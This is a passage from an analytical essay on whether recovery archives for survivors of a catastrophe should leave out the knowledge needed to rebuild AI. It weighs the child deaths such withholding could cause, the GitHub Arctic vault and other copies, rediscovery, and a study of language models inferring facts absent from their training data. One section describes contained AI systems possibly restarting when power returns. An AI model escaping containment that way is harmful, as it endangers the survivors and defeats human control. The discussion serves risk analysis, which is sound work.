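Whether a whole percentage point is realistic depends on how much the missing knowledge would have reduced mortality. American infant mortality fell by a little over two points between 1950 and 1997, from just under 3% to about 0.7%. Vaccines, antibiotics, higher incomes and better care of newborns account for much of that, and most of them do not depend on computers. Nobody has measured computing's share of the improvement, but if it were a quarter, the extra mortality would be about 0.55 points and the delay would cause 1.1 million deaths.

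A poorer society might lose more, because slower growth would also delay clinics, clean water and good roads. Worldwide, 4% of children still died before age 15 in 2020, according to Our World in Data. *Children in rich countries are much less likely to die* (Hannah Ritchie, 2025) gives rates of 0.4% in the European Union and 0.6% in the United States. Most of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from differences in money and organisation rather than scanners, but money and organisation would be somewhat harder to come by without computers.

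People waiting for better technology also risk extinction from an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other natural disaster. Ord estimates this risk at about one in 10,000 per century, which is about one in 20,000 over a 50-year delay. If the society had 200 million people, the expected number of deaths among them would be about 10,000, far fewer than the two million children.

Ord's figure fits well with the fossil record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate a limit on the natural extinction rate from how long humans have survived. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of one in 14,000, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. From the two-million-year record of the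 genus *Homo*, they conclude that the rate is likely below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century. Their method also covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of yet. They considered whether humans might have been lucky, since only a species that survives can ask the question, and found that this was unlikely to change the result much.

A natural disaster that didn't kill everyone could still ruin a recovery. The review *Extinction of the human species* reports estimates ranging from one eruption as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, every 60,000 years to one every six million years, and says that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could kill everyone. Survivors living from one harvest to the next would fare worse after such an eruption than a rich country with stored food. But even at a rate of one every 60,000 years, the chance of one during a 50-year delay is less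 than one in a thousand.

Someone who gives future generations equal weight may take the small extinction risk more seriously, but by the same reasoning the danger from AI matters far more. At four million births a year, 40 billion people would be born over 10,000 years, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing those lives equals two million expected deaths. In the earlier worked example, however, withholding had to reduce the danger from AI by 1.7 percentage points, which is 340 times the natural extinction risk from a 50-year delay. Natural extinction therefore matters much less to the archivist's choice than the children's deaths do, at least for anyone who cares about the people living through the delay as well as their distant descendants.

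### Whether recovery could stall for good

A permanent stall would be much worse than a delay. Rodriguez puts the odds of regaining technological civilization at between 97% and 99.99%, based on the chance that no natural disaster wipes out humanity first. She guesses that if history ran again, industry would appear about 10,000 years after farming. Allowing for what survivors inherit, she estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on more pessimistic assumptions.

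She guesses that inherited knowledge would make recovery 1.1 to 2 times as fast, that healthier and faster-growing populations would multiply that speed by 1.1 to 3, and that surviving institutions and values would multiply it by another 5 to 10. Even all the knowledge in books would then at most halve the recovery time. Computing is a small part of that knowledge, and survivors would not need it until late in the recovery. These figures are guesses, as she says, but they give little support to the fear that an archive without computing would prevent humanity from recovering.

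A weakness of Rodriguez's method is that it counts a recovery as failed only if humanity dies out, so a society that stayed poor for 30,000 years would count as a slow success. Rodriguez herself describes how a society could get stuck when farmers grow barely enough to feed everyone, because nobody dares to risk a harvest on a new technique. She also gives examples of people losing skills. Builders mostly stopped making concrete after the fall of Rome, although the Pantheon was still standing, and islanders in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes.

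When Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later, she thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for a very long time. This also matters for withholding, because people farming in a hostile climate would have a greater need for weather forecasts and new crop varieties. Florian Jehn (2024) is also more cautious about the early stages. He estimates that the step to early farming or herding typically takes around 2,000 years, or possibly 500 after a partial setback, and only if the climate is as warm and stable as it has been since the last ice age. Rodriguez expects farming to return within years, but computing would make hardly any difference during the period they disagree about.

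Dartnell thinks energy would be the hard part. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said most of the easy oil is gone but some countries still have plenty of coal near the surface. Survivors without coal could smelt metal with charcoal, as Brazil still does on a large scale, and generate electricity from rivers and wind. He doubts they could go straight to solar panels, because only a society that already has plenty of energy could make them. None of the steps he describes requires a computer before a society has roughly the industry of the mid-twentieth century.

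Recovery usually means regaining today's technology, which includes computers and AI. MacAskill's figure of over 95% is the chance of recovery in this sense. If an archive kept survivors from computers and AI forever, they would never recover by this definition, however healthy and comfortable they were. An archivist who accepts the definition can therefore support withholding this knowledge only temporarily. A different measure of success is needed if the archivist would be content with a society that had railways and antibiotics but never regained computers.

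### An AI model as a teacher

Survivors would lose little in the early stages. The one important exception is open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about four gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop without the internet. The first generation of survivors might find such a model more useful than most of the books in the archive.

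Dartnell complained that existing libraries tell readers how people do things now, but not how to build an advanced society from nothing, and he called Wikipedia a mess. A survivor with an AI model could instead describe their tools and materials, ask what to try next, and ask again when something goes wrong. They could also have it translate a manual from a language nobody nearby can read.

Such models make mistakes, however, and state them as fluently as facts. Models small enough to run on a laptop tend to store less knowledge and produce more false information than the largest ones. A common recipe for the rehydration drink is six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt in a litre of clean water. If a model swapped the two amounts, the drink could kill a child. Mistakes are more likely in long procedures. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are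 independent, it will get all the steps of a 20-step procedure right only 36% of the time.

Today a careful user can check an AI model's answer with a doctor or a search engine. Survivors might have only the archive, so a model would be safest as a guide to printed books that give exact doses and recipes. They might also distrust the model if AI had caused the collapse, and they could not easily tell whether that particular model was safe.

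An archivist who wants to withhold AI would have to leave out this teacher, because the program that runs the model contains the network's design, including the attention formula, and a working model shows that the method succeeds. Only the first generation or two would benefit from the teacher, since few laptops would last longer than that. The danger would come much later, and only if somebody had copied the program or written down how it worked. Withholding the model to keep the method from later generations could therefore deprive the first survivors of the best tutor available to them.

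### Machines left from the catastrophe

Survivors of an AI catastrophe may also have to deal with the machines that took part in it. Gruetzemacher warns that contained AI systems could start up again when power returns. Before reconnecting a district, people rebuilding a grid therefore need to know whether it includes a data centre and how to recognise one. A data centre is typically a large building with few windows, rows of metal cabinets, heavy power lines and a great deal of cooling equipment. Survivors should cut its power and network cables first, then remove the drives that hold its software. Military drones and driverless vehicles would need similar care.

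A few pages could explain all this without explaining how to train a network. The mildest form of withholding would keep those pages. An archive that hid the existence of AI would have to omit them, and its readers might switch on a dangerous machine because they mistook it for a warehouse.

The danger would fade with time. Drives that store data as electric charge can start to lose it after a few years without power, and other parts fail over the following decades. Survivors would therefore need the warning most while some people still remembered what the machines were. This makes printing it less valuable, though memories would be patchy and many of the experts would be dead. A guide to finding data centres would also help anyone who wanted to salvage their chips, so it should probably tell readers to destroy the processors along with the drives.

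Survivors would also have trouble running ordinary machines. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dartnell for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that many newer tractors and cars stop working properly without regular internet updates or a computer to diagnose their faults. Survivors who understood some software might be able to fix this. Without that knowledge, they would have to find older tractors or go back to horses.

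### Deciding for people who cannot object

Survivors would bear all these losses without having agreed to them. If the archive hid the subject completely, they would not know what to ask for. Dartnell would avoid the problem by including everything and letting their society choose what to adopt.

But he also said in the interview that he drafted a guide to setting up a democracy for *The Knowledge* and threw it away, partly because he realised that whoever has "the biggest gun" makes such decisions. If he is right, a complete archive may leave the choice about AI to the strongest group rather than to survivors in general. An AI disaster would spread beyond that group's borders, and neither its neighbours nor later generations would have consented to the risk.

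Archivists already choose for people they cannot consult, and scientists sometimes withhold details of dangerous pathogens without asking everyone who might find them useful. The case for deciding on the survivors' behalf is strongest when one group's mistake could harm everybody and nobody could undo it.

An archivist filling a vault today does not know how the catastrophe will happen, but the people who live through it may learn a good deal about what went wrong. They might conclude that the danger came from one avoidable practice, or that AI had nothing to do with the collapse. The archivist would then have deprived them of useful knowledge because of an outdated guess.

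Withholding could also put some survivors in the power of others. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Rodriguez points out that society might collapse on one continent and carry on elsewhere almost undisturbed. The less damaged places could keep their engineers and computers, while people who had lost everything would depend on the archive. In the Second World War, Britain built electronic machines called Colossus to help break the German high command's ciphers, and kept them secret until the 1970s. A country with computers could similarly read the messages of neighbours who didn't know such machines existed. It could also develop AI, and those neighbours would not understand what it was doing well enough to object.

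The survivors could avoid this by giving up computers together, but Rodriguez doubts that every group would agree to abandon a useful technology, or that anyone could enforce such an agreement without advanced technology. Sharing everything through the archive would be fairer, but it could bring in more competitors, which makes a catastrophe more likely in Gan's model. An archivist may therefore have to choose between a monopoly and a race with more competitors.

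Archivists could at least tell survivors what they left out and why. Survivors could then judge the reasons for themselves, and those who disagreed could look for the missing knowledge elsewhere. That would be fairer than hiding the omission, but it would also make survivors more likely to recover the knowledge.

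## The copies that already exist and the people who keep them

Even if one archivist leaves out the knowledge needed to build AI, survivors could learn it from any other copy that outlasts the collapse. A few copies are in vaults designed to store them for a thousand years, but many more are on phones, on library shelves and in people's memories.

### The vault in the Arctic

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code, keeps the best-known copy in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands in the Arctic. GitHub's *Preserving open source software for future generations* gives two reasons for the project. People may abandon or forget software that is vital today, and a global catastrophe could destroy everything on modern storage media within a few generations, though GitHub considers this much less likely.

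On 2 February 2020 GitHub took a snapshot of its public repositories, the folders that hold each project's files. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, the snapshot included every project with at least 250 stars, which users give to projects they like. It also included projects with at least one star and a change in the year before the snapshot, and any project changed since GitHub announced the plan in November 2019. Piql, a Norwegian storage company, wrote the 21 terabytes of data onto 186 reels of film, which reached the mine in July 2020.

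According to TechRadar's *A video of GitHub's extraordinary deep-freeze archiving project has emerged*, each reel has 65,000 frames, most of them QR codes. An average frame stores about 1.7 megabytes. Reading one by eye at one bit a second would take more than five months without sleep. Survivors would need a camera and a working computer to use most of the vault, although every reel also has a guide in ordinary writing that explains how to recover the data.

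Two years later GitHub added the Tech Tree, a collection for readers who have no computer, which it describes in *If you don't make it beautiful, it's for sure doomed*. The collection consists mostly of ordinary readable pages about software, computers and the technologies behind them. GitHub also added the full text of Wikipedia in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish, and all of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions.

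The Tech Tree does almost the opposite of withholding. GitHub (2020) planned for it to cover microprocessors, electronics and semiconductors, and hoped it might help readers rebuild computers to run the stored software. Jon Evans, who founded the archive programme, describes the result more modestly in Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree*. He calls it a collection of resources more than a guide, and points out that it consists almost entirely of existing works, none of them written for unknown readers in the distant future. The Tech Tree could not supply the tacit knowledge of chip plant workers, but survivors would learn from it which materials and methods to try.

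### Machine-learning code on the film

GitHub chose projects by popularity and recent activity, whatever their subject, so the snapshot included machine learning software. By early 2020, PyTorch and TensorFlow, the most widely used tools for training neural networks, each had more than 30,000 stars, over a hundred times the threshold.

Boa (2020), a dataset of GitHub projects from Iowa State University, suggests how much more there was. In August 2020 it covered 1,558 Python projects that used such tools, had at least 80 stars and mentioned a subject such as machine learning in their descriptions. Some were too new for the February snapshot, but most of the others would have qualified. The film also contains teaching material, including a machine-learning course whose makers announced its inclusion on a web page titled *Our ML class was selected*.

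GitHub's rules also covered the code for early large language models. OpenAI's repository for GPT-2, a model it released in 2019, defines the whole network in fewer than 200 lines of Python. Nvidia's Megatron-LM shows how to spread training over hundreds of processors. A smaller OpenAI project trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing, an early form of the method later used to turn text predictors into chatbots. The film also contains Python and the Linux operating system, so a society with suitable computers would have nearly all the software it needed.

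The GitHub snapshot probably contains few large trained models. GitHub does not accept ordinary files over 100 megabytes, and the parameters of even the smallest GPT-2 take up about 500 megabytes, so programmers had to download them from OpenAI. The snapshot also predates GPT-3, the much larger model that OpenAI announced in May 2020 and that persuaded many people to keep building bigger ones. Readers of the film could learn how to train a language model without learning how much they might gain from making it larger.

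A second snapshot would fill that gap. TechRadar quotes GitHub's plan to review the programme every five years and perhaps copy its public code again. According to heise online's *GitHub*, GitHub had 630 million projects by October 2025, and six of the ten most active open-source ones were AI tools. They included Ollama, which runs open-weight models on an ordinary computer. GitHub's decision about a second snapshot could easily have more effect on what survivors know about AI than the contents of any new recovery archive.

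### Copies in libraries and on the Moon

GitHub's *The Arctic Code Vault starts production* (2020) reports that the company's advisers recommended smaller deposits elsewhere in case people lost or forgot the Arctic vault. GitHub therefore gave film copies of its most popular and most widely used projects to the Bodleian Library in Oxford, the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt and Stanford Libraries in California, and kept a fourth set at its headquarters.

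Each set has more than 17,000 repositories. GitHub's *Greatest Hits* describes these as the projects most likely to be of practical use, though each set also includes about 5,000 chosen at random for historians. Anyone who wanted to withhold machine learning would have to worry about these sets in particular, because they concentrate the useful material and are much easier to reach than an Arctic mine.

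The cases complicate matters further. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation had advised that people would not preserve an ugly archive, so GitHub (2020) commissioned an artist, Alex Maki-Jokela, to decorate the cases with 3D printing and AI-generated images. Some of the software that produced the art is on the film inside. Removing every mention of AI from the written guide would still leave the cases as examples of what AI can do.

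Other organisations have more of the same code. By July 2020 the Internet Archive had saved about 55 terabytes of GitHub data, and Software Heritage, a non-profit that collects source code, had more than 130 million projects from GitHub and elsewhere. Microsoft's Project Silica had written 6,000 popular repositories into quartz glass as a trial.

The Arch Mission Foundation has sent several libraries toward the Moon. One crash-landed there, and another missed and may be in the South Pacific, according to the foundation's *Featured Content*. A third, which landed safely in February 2024, consists of 16 layers of nickel and includes the English Wikipedia. The foundation's *Galactic Legacy Archive (Intuitive Machines, 2024)* explains that readers could see part of its contents with a microscope. In March 2025 a lander delivered another copy of Wikipedia, encoded in DNA, according to *THE Pyramid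 LIBRARY (Firefly, 2025)*, also from the foundation.

The lunar copies hardly affect the archivist's decision, since anyone who could fetch them would already have rockets and almost certainly computers. The foundation's private library is more concerning because the foundation has also placed libraries on Earth. It has 60 million pages on every subject, at every level of education, and includes software. For privacy and copyright reasons, the foundation lets nobody now living read it, so outsiders cannot check what it contains about AI.

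### Copies that nobody planned

Most copies of this knowledge exist because somebody wanted to use them. There are around 20,000 universities in the world. If each has five printed books that explain how to train a neural network, university libraries have about 100,000 copies. Students, engineers and bookshops have additional copies.

The English Wikipedia, including pictures, is roughly 100 gigabytes and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A free program called Kiwix lets people keep it on a phone and read it without the internet. Nobody has a reliable count of these offline copies, but people who prepare for disasters recommend the program to one another. They are also more likely than most people to own a hand-cranked charger, which could power the phone during a blackout.

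Open-weight models have spread even more widely. In March 2025 Meta announced that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. Many of those were repeat downloads by automated systems, and people have since deleted many of the others. Even if only one download in 10,000 is still on a disk, there are 100,000 copies of Llama alone. The accompanying files describe the design of the network.

Survivors would also find plenty of processors. For more than a decade, phone makers have sold over a billion smartphones a year, each far faster than any computer of the 1960s. A salvaged phone could run a small neural network, though survivors couldn't learn from it how to make another. The supply of working phones would shrink over the following decades as batteries, solder joints and other parts failed.

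Programmers may also carry some of this knowledge in memory. GitHub had more than 180 million users by October 2025. About 36 million joined that year, including 5.2 million in India, according to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026). Suppose a catastrophe kills 99.9% of people, as in MacAskill's example, and programmers die at the same rate as everyone else. About 180,000 GitHub users would survive. If one in a hundred could write a simple neural network from memory, there would be 1,800 such people. The true number could be a few hundred, because many accounts belong to people who can barely program or to nobody.

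These people might have no computer for years, and nearly all of them would be dead within seventy years. Their knowledge would outlast them only if they taught it or wrote it down. After an AI catastrophe they might choose to withhold it, and they would have a much better idea than today's archivists of what had gone wrong.

### How long the copies last

The most common copies are generally the least durable. The table gives rough lifetimes for storage media without regular maintenance.

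| Medium | How long the data lasts | What a reader needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid-state drive | May start to fade after a few years without power | Electricity and a compatible computer |
| Magnetic tape | About 30 years | The right type of tape drive and a computer |
| Hard disk | Some decades, though its moving parts may fail sooner | A compatible computer, and often repairs in a clean room |
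| Acid-free paper | A few centuries in a cool, dry place | Knowledge of the language |
| Piql's film | Estimates from 500 to 2,000 years | A magnifier for text, a camera and computer for coded data |
| Quartz glass | More than 10,000 years | Special optical equipment and a computer |
| Etched nickel | Longer still, according to its makers | A microscope |

Nobody has kept Piql's film for 500 years, so its lifetime is an extrapolation, as are those of quartz glass and etched nickel. People still use more fragile media because they cost less. Fifty large hard disks could store 50 million e-books for about $10,000. At Piql's price of roughly $30 a gigabyte, the same capacity on film would cost about $30 million.

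In his post on second runs, MacAskill argues that if power grids are down for years, decay, corrosion or fire will eventually destroy nearly all digital archives that nobody maintains. A disk that survives may still be useless, because reading it takes working hardware, the right operating system and a chain of other programs. He also doubts that a collapsed civilization would have the equipment to read data stored in quartz glass or DNA.

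One reader thought he was underestimating how easily people can copy files. Every disk eventually fails, but people can copy its contents to a new disk each time before that happens. The reader compared this to DNA, which outlives the people who carry it, but acknowledged that the copying would stop if survivors went too long without being able to make storage devices. Another reader expected technology to recover in less than a century, while some hard disks still worked, and pointed out that books are cheap and easy to read.

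The disagreement is largely about how often survivors would copy their files. Suppose that a million digital copies survive the collapse, and let R be the average number of copies that each one leaves ten years later, including itself if it still works. After t decades the expected number is

1,000,000 × Rᵗ.

If R is 0.5, about a thousand copies remain after a century and only one after two centuries. If R is 0.9, more than 120,000 remain after two centuries. If R is above one, the number of copies grows. Few survivors would go to much trouble to preserve a machine-learning library for its own sake. But people usually copy a whole disk at once, so somebody who wanted Wikipedia's medical articles would probably copy the article on neural networks too.

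MacAskill was writing about alignment research, and far fewer people keep copies of it than of general works on computing. The compiler of another digital archive, which preserves the ideas of the effective altruism movement, made a similar distinction when imagining that only New Zealand had survived. They expected its laptops and university libraries to contain more than enough general knowledge to rebuild society, and thought that mainly niche material would be lost. They also came to doubt that people could reach files on New Zealand's cloud servers without the parts of the internet in other countries.

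On this evidence, MacAskill is probably right about most alignment research and about very large trained models, which need special hardware. The basic methods of machine learning are much harder to lose because they are in printed textbooks as well as on disks. The textbooks would still be useful without electricity, as long as enough people could read them.

### The odds of losing every copy

Suppose there are n copies, and each has the same chance s of surviving until someone uses it, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that all of them are lost is

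(1 − s)ⁿ.

If each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of surviving, the chance of losing them all is about one in 23,000. The result depends almost entirely on n × s, the expected number of survivors, which is ten here. An even chance of losing all 100,000 of the university textbooks estimated above would require each book's chance of survival to be about one in 144,000.

The value of s has to allow for whether the book survives fire and damp, and whether somebody finds it, understands its language and recognises what it is good for. These requirements could make s much smaller than the chance that the paper survives, but one in 144,000 is still very low for a book in a library.

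The formula's weakness is that it assumes each copy's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that there are ten equally likely futures. In nine of them no copy survives, and in the tenth each copy has a 10% chance of surviving. Each copy's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of losing all 1,000 is now 90%, and adding another million copies would not lower it.

Many copies could be lost to the same cause. Solid-state drives lose data at similar ages wherever they are. A nuclear explosion at high altitude could damage electronics across a continent. If survivors have no computers, they can use neither the coded film in Svalbard nor the memory card in a kitchen drawer. Survivors who blamed AI for the deaths of their families might also burn textbooks and smash disks wherever they found them.

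A mixture of media offers some protection, because paper does not need electricity and film in an Arctic mine is safe from a fire in a city library. It is hard to think of a single cause, other than a worldwide campaign of destruction, that would eliminate the books, the film, the disks and the programmers within a century. After five centuries, however, the programmers and disks would be long gone, most of the paper might have rotted, and survivors might depend on whatever the makers of film and nickel archives had chosen to include.

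An archivist's choice therefore matters more the longer the setback lasts. Survivors of a short setback would have so many other sources that leaving machine learning out of an archive would hardly matter, but after a very long one, a durable archive might be the only source left.

### Twenty archivists and one rule

Even then, every durable archive would have to omit the subject. Suppose 20 projects decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of leaving it out. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To raise that chance to 50%, each project would have to be 96.6% likely to omit the subject, and to raise it to 90%, each would have to be 99.5% likely.

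Combined with a 50% chance that all other copies disappear, these odds give the gap only a 6% chance of lasting, and less if survivors might work the methods out again. That is below the break-even minimum of about 9% in the earlier example where survivors suffered the full harm of withholding even if the gap closed.

However, the archivists may not decide independently, and a shared rule would make them more likely to all leave the subject out. If there were a 50% chance of a rule that all 20 obeyed, and they otherwise decided separately, the chance that they all left it out would rise from 12% to 56%. One effective rule would help more than making each archivist considerably more cautious.

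Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The problem arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone but judge the step differently, so the one who views it most favourably decides the matter by going ahead. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that someone will overestimate the benefits enough to take a harmful step.

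In their model, each of N people estimates the true value V of the step with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that a given person acts is

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the step is harmful, with a value of −1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of taking it by mistake. With four people the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%.

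Bostrom and his co-authors give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was making the Cold War worse by keeping policy in the hands of a small elite, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. Whether or not the magazine was right, the four governments could keep the secret only as long as everyone else who could work it out also chose to keep quiet.

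An archivist who includes machine learning is in much the same position as the magazine. But the curse is a reason for restraint only if including the subject does more harm than good. If it does more good, the one archivist who includes it corrects the mistake of the other nineteen, and having more people able to act is an advantage. The model therefore cannot settle whether to withhold the knowledge, but it does show why a decision to withhold would be so hard to carry out.

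The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They might begin by sharing their evidence and reasons. This is awkward for archivists, because discussing in detail which chapters are dangerous would also show readers which ones to look for. People also often still disagree after a full discussion.

They could also correct for the curse privately. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most, so they bid less than they think it is worth. Similarly, an archivist could ask how good an idea it would be to include the material if every other archivist had decided against it. In one of the paper's examples, someone who alone can act should do so whenever they estimate the value to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 times the typical error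 when two people can act, and to 1 times the typical error when four can.

A third approach is to accept the group's decision even while disagreeing with it. At present this would count against withholding, since most archivists include material on computing and a lone dissenter would have to do the same. But hardly any of them seem to have considered whether knowledge of AI could endanger survivors, so their agreement is weak evidence on that question.

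### Who could enforce a rule

No treaty or international agency controls what people may put in a recovery archive, but governments have some influence over particular sites. The Arctic World Archive, which houses GitHub's film, is a joint venture between Piql and a mining company owned by the Norwegian state, so Norway could probably restrict future deposits there. It would have no say over the sets in Alexandria or Stanford.

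Copyright already limits what archivists can copy, but it does little to keep the knowledge needed to rebuild advanced AI out of archives. Most of the important machine-learning software is licensed for anyone to copy, and a copyright owner who objected would be protecting income, whether or not the work was dangerous.

A voluntary rule among the makers of large archives seems more realistic, because there are few of them. At $30 a gigabyte, film for a 21-terabyte snapshot would cost about $630,000, which only companies, governments and well-funded foundations can afford. Perhaps a few dozen people decide what goes into the most durable archives. A rule would still go against a strong professional tradition, since librarians generally oppose censorship and GitHub's stated mission is to preserve open-source software for everyone.

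Anyone can already propose additions to the Tech Tree or deletions from it on the archive's public project page, which GitHub (2020) set up to collect suggestions. A campaigner could ask the company to drop the works on semiconductors from the next version. But the request would be public, and a later snapshot of GitHub could include a list of the proposed deletions.

Checking compliance would be harder than reaching an agreement. The Arch Mission Foundation accepts private archives from sponsors and partners, keeps their contents secret for as long as the owners wish, and says some may be encrypted. A sponsor could include a machine-learning library without any other archivist knowing. An agreement among archivists also wouldn't bind individuals who download Wikipedia to read offline.

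### Recalling what is already stored

The Svalbard film would be fairly easy to recall, because it is all in one place and its guide gives the location of every repository. Someone who wanted to remove PyTorch would know which reel to open. But the film cannot be erased and rewritten, so they would have to cut out the frames, black them out or replace the reel. They would also have to find all the tutorials, student projects and modified copies that contain the same methods, and edit the index so it did not point to the gaps.

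To recall the other film sets, GitHub would need the consent of three libraries in three countries, because it gave the sets away. The Internet Archive and Software Heritage would also have to agree, and their collections exist to prevent this kind of loss. The copies on the Moon and the models on people's laptops could not be recalled.

A partial recall would do almost nothing if the setback lasted a century, because survivors would still have the textbooks. It might matter after 500 years, when the film could be among the last readable copies. But anyone seeking a recall would have to persuade Oxford, Alexandria and Stanford to give up part of their collections now for the sake of that distant case, and to damage an archive whose other contents might be just as valuable to the same survivors.

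## Whether withheld knowledge would be worked out again

Even if no record of machine learning survived and no one was left to teach it, the survivors' descendants could rediscover it, as people first discovered it in the twentieth century. If they did so before they had fast chips, withholding the knowledge would not have delayed advanced AI.

### Discoveries made more than once

In their 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that talent matters, but that an invention depends heavily on whether the surrounding culture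 already has the parts it needs and a use for the result.

The list of paired discoveries is weaker evidence for rediscovery than its length suggests. Many of the pairs differ in important ways, and the discoverers had usually read the same books and used similar instruments. A few million survivors with a handful of universities might not repeat what a large, well-connected scientific world did. The list also cannot include discoveries that everybody missed.

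The historian of science Derek de Solla Price tried to estimate those in 1963. He used a larger list by the sociologist Robert Merton, with 179 double discoveries and 51 triple ones. If each possible discovery attracts μ independent discoverers on average, and chance decides who finds what, the probability that exactly k people make it is

e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

Double discoveries should then outnumber triple ones by a factor of 3/μ. The real ratio is about 3.5, so μ is a little under one. Price used a value of one, which implies that researchers miss 37% of the discoveries within reach. Later researchers can try again, though. If each generation has a 37% chance of missing a given discovery, three generations in a row would miss only about 5% of discoveries.

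Many discoveries in computing were also made more than once. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker built a transistor in Paris in 1948, within months of the first one at Bell Labs in New Jersey, which they did not know about. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce separately invented the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer in wartime Berlin while British and American engineers were building theirs. Researchers found versions of backpropagation, the chain-rule method of training neural networks, at least four times between 1960 and 1986.

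The transformer is a less certain case. One team at Google published it in 2017 and other groups copied it, so nobody can tell how soon another group would have found it. Some of its parts were older, including attention, which researchers had added to translation systems in 2014. Survivors might also manage without the transformer. If chips improved at their earlier rate, cheaper computing would make up for its estimated 350-fold advantage in about 22 years.

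Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities, so it allows for survivors reaching advanced AI by a different route, perhaps without transformers or even silicon. It gives no date, so an archivist who accepts it can still hope that withholding knowledge will delay advanced AI by a century, but not that it will permanently prevent a civilization that keeps doing research from building it.

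### Knowing that it can be done

The Nth Country Experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967 at what is now the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. The laboratory asked three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. They usually worked two at a time and spent about three person-years on the design, which the laboratory judged credible.

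The physicists designed a weapon on paper without building it, so they avoided most of the practical difficulties that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. They also had two decades of published physics to read. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they knew from the beginning that nuclear weapons worked.

A simple model shows how much that knowledge is worth. Suppose there are N equally promising approaches, at most one of which works, and a researcher gives probability p to the idea that any of them does. After k failures, the chance that the next approach succeeds is

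p / (N − pk).

If a researcher is certain that one of ten equally promising approaches works, the first attempt has a 10% chance of success. The chance for the next attempt rises to 20% after five failures and 50% after eight. A researcher who thinks there is only a 20% chance that any of the ten works would give the first attempt a 2% chance, and after eight failures would give the next one only 2.4%. If each attempt costs a twentieth of the prize, it is worth making only when its chance of success is above 5%, so only the first researcher should start, and should continue until an approach works.

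News that something has been done has shortened other people's search for how to do it. In 1609 Galileo heard that a Dutchman had made a spyglass, and he soon built one from a rough description. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model and its training method.

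Knowing that something can be made encourages people to keep trying, but they may still try the wrong methods. Europeans admired Chinese porcelain for centuries and knew that people could make it. They tried glass, crushed shells and various clays, but did not produce true porcelain until 1708, in Saxony.

Archivists cannot hide every sign that thinking machines are possible, because the human brain is itself such a sign. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used what biologists knew about nerve cells to propose networks of simple artificial ones. The training task behind language models is older still. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov counted by hand how often vowels and consonants follow one another in 20,000 letters of a Pushkin poem, and in 1948 Claude Shannon produced imitation English from similar letter statistics. Survivors would lack evidence that a very large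 network trained on this task acquires general abilities, which most experts in the first civilization did not expect until they saw it.

### Inferring what has been removed

Researchers can leave an idea out of a language model's training data and test whether the model works it out, an experiment nobody can run on the history of the twentieth century.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can infer a fact that no single training document states. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 additional training on five kinds of scattered evidence:

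| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | Distances from an unnamed city to distant known cities | Which city it was |
| Coins | Results of single coin flips | How biased each coin was |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of an unnamed function | The function's definition |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two functions, with no names to tell them apart | Which two functions produced them |
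| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | The value of each hidden number |

In the first task, GPT-3.5 correctly named cities such as Paris and Lagos 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the food people eat there, though the extra training contained only distances and directions. In the parity task, it assigned the right values an average probability of 80%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks both models attempted.

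But the hidden facts were very simple, and the researchers had built each set of examples around them. The models struggled with the more complicated functions and did poorly in absolute terms on the mixtures. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous in this way. They did not let the models reason in writing, which a human researcher would naturally do.

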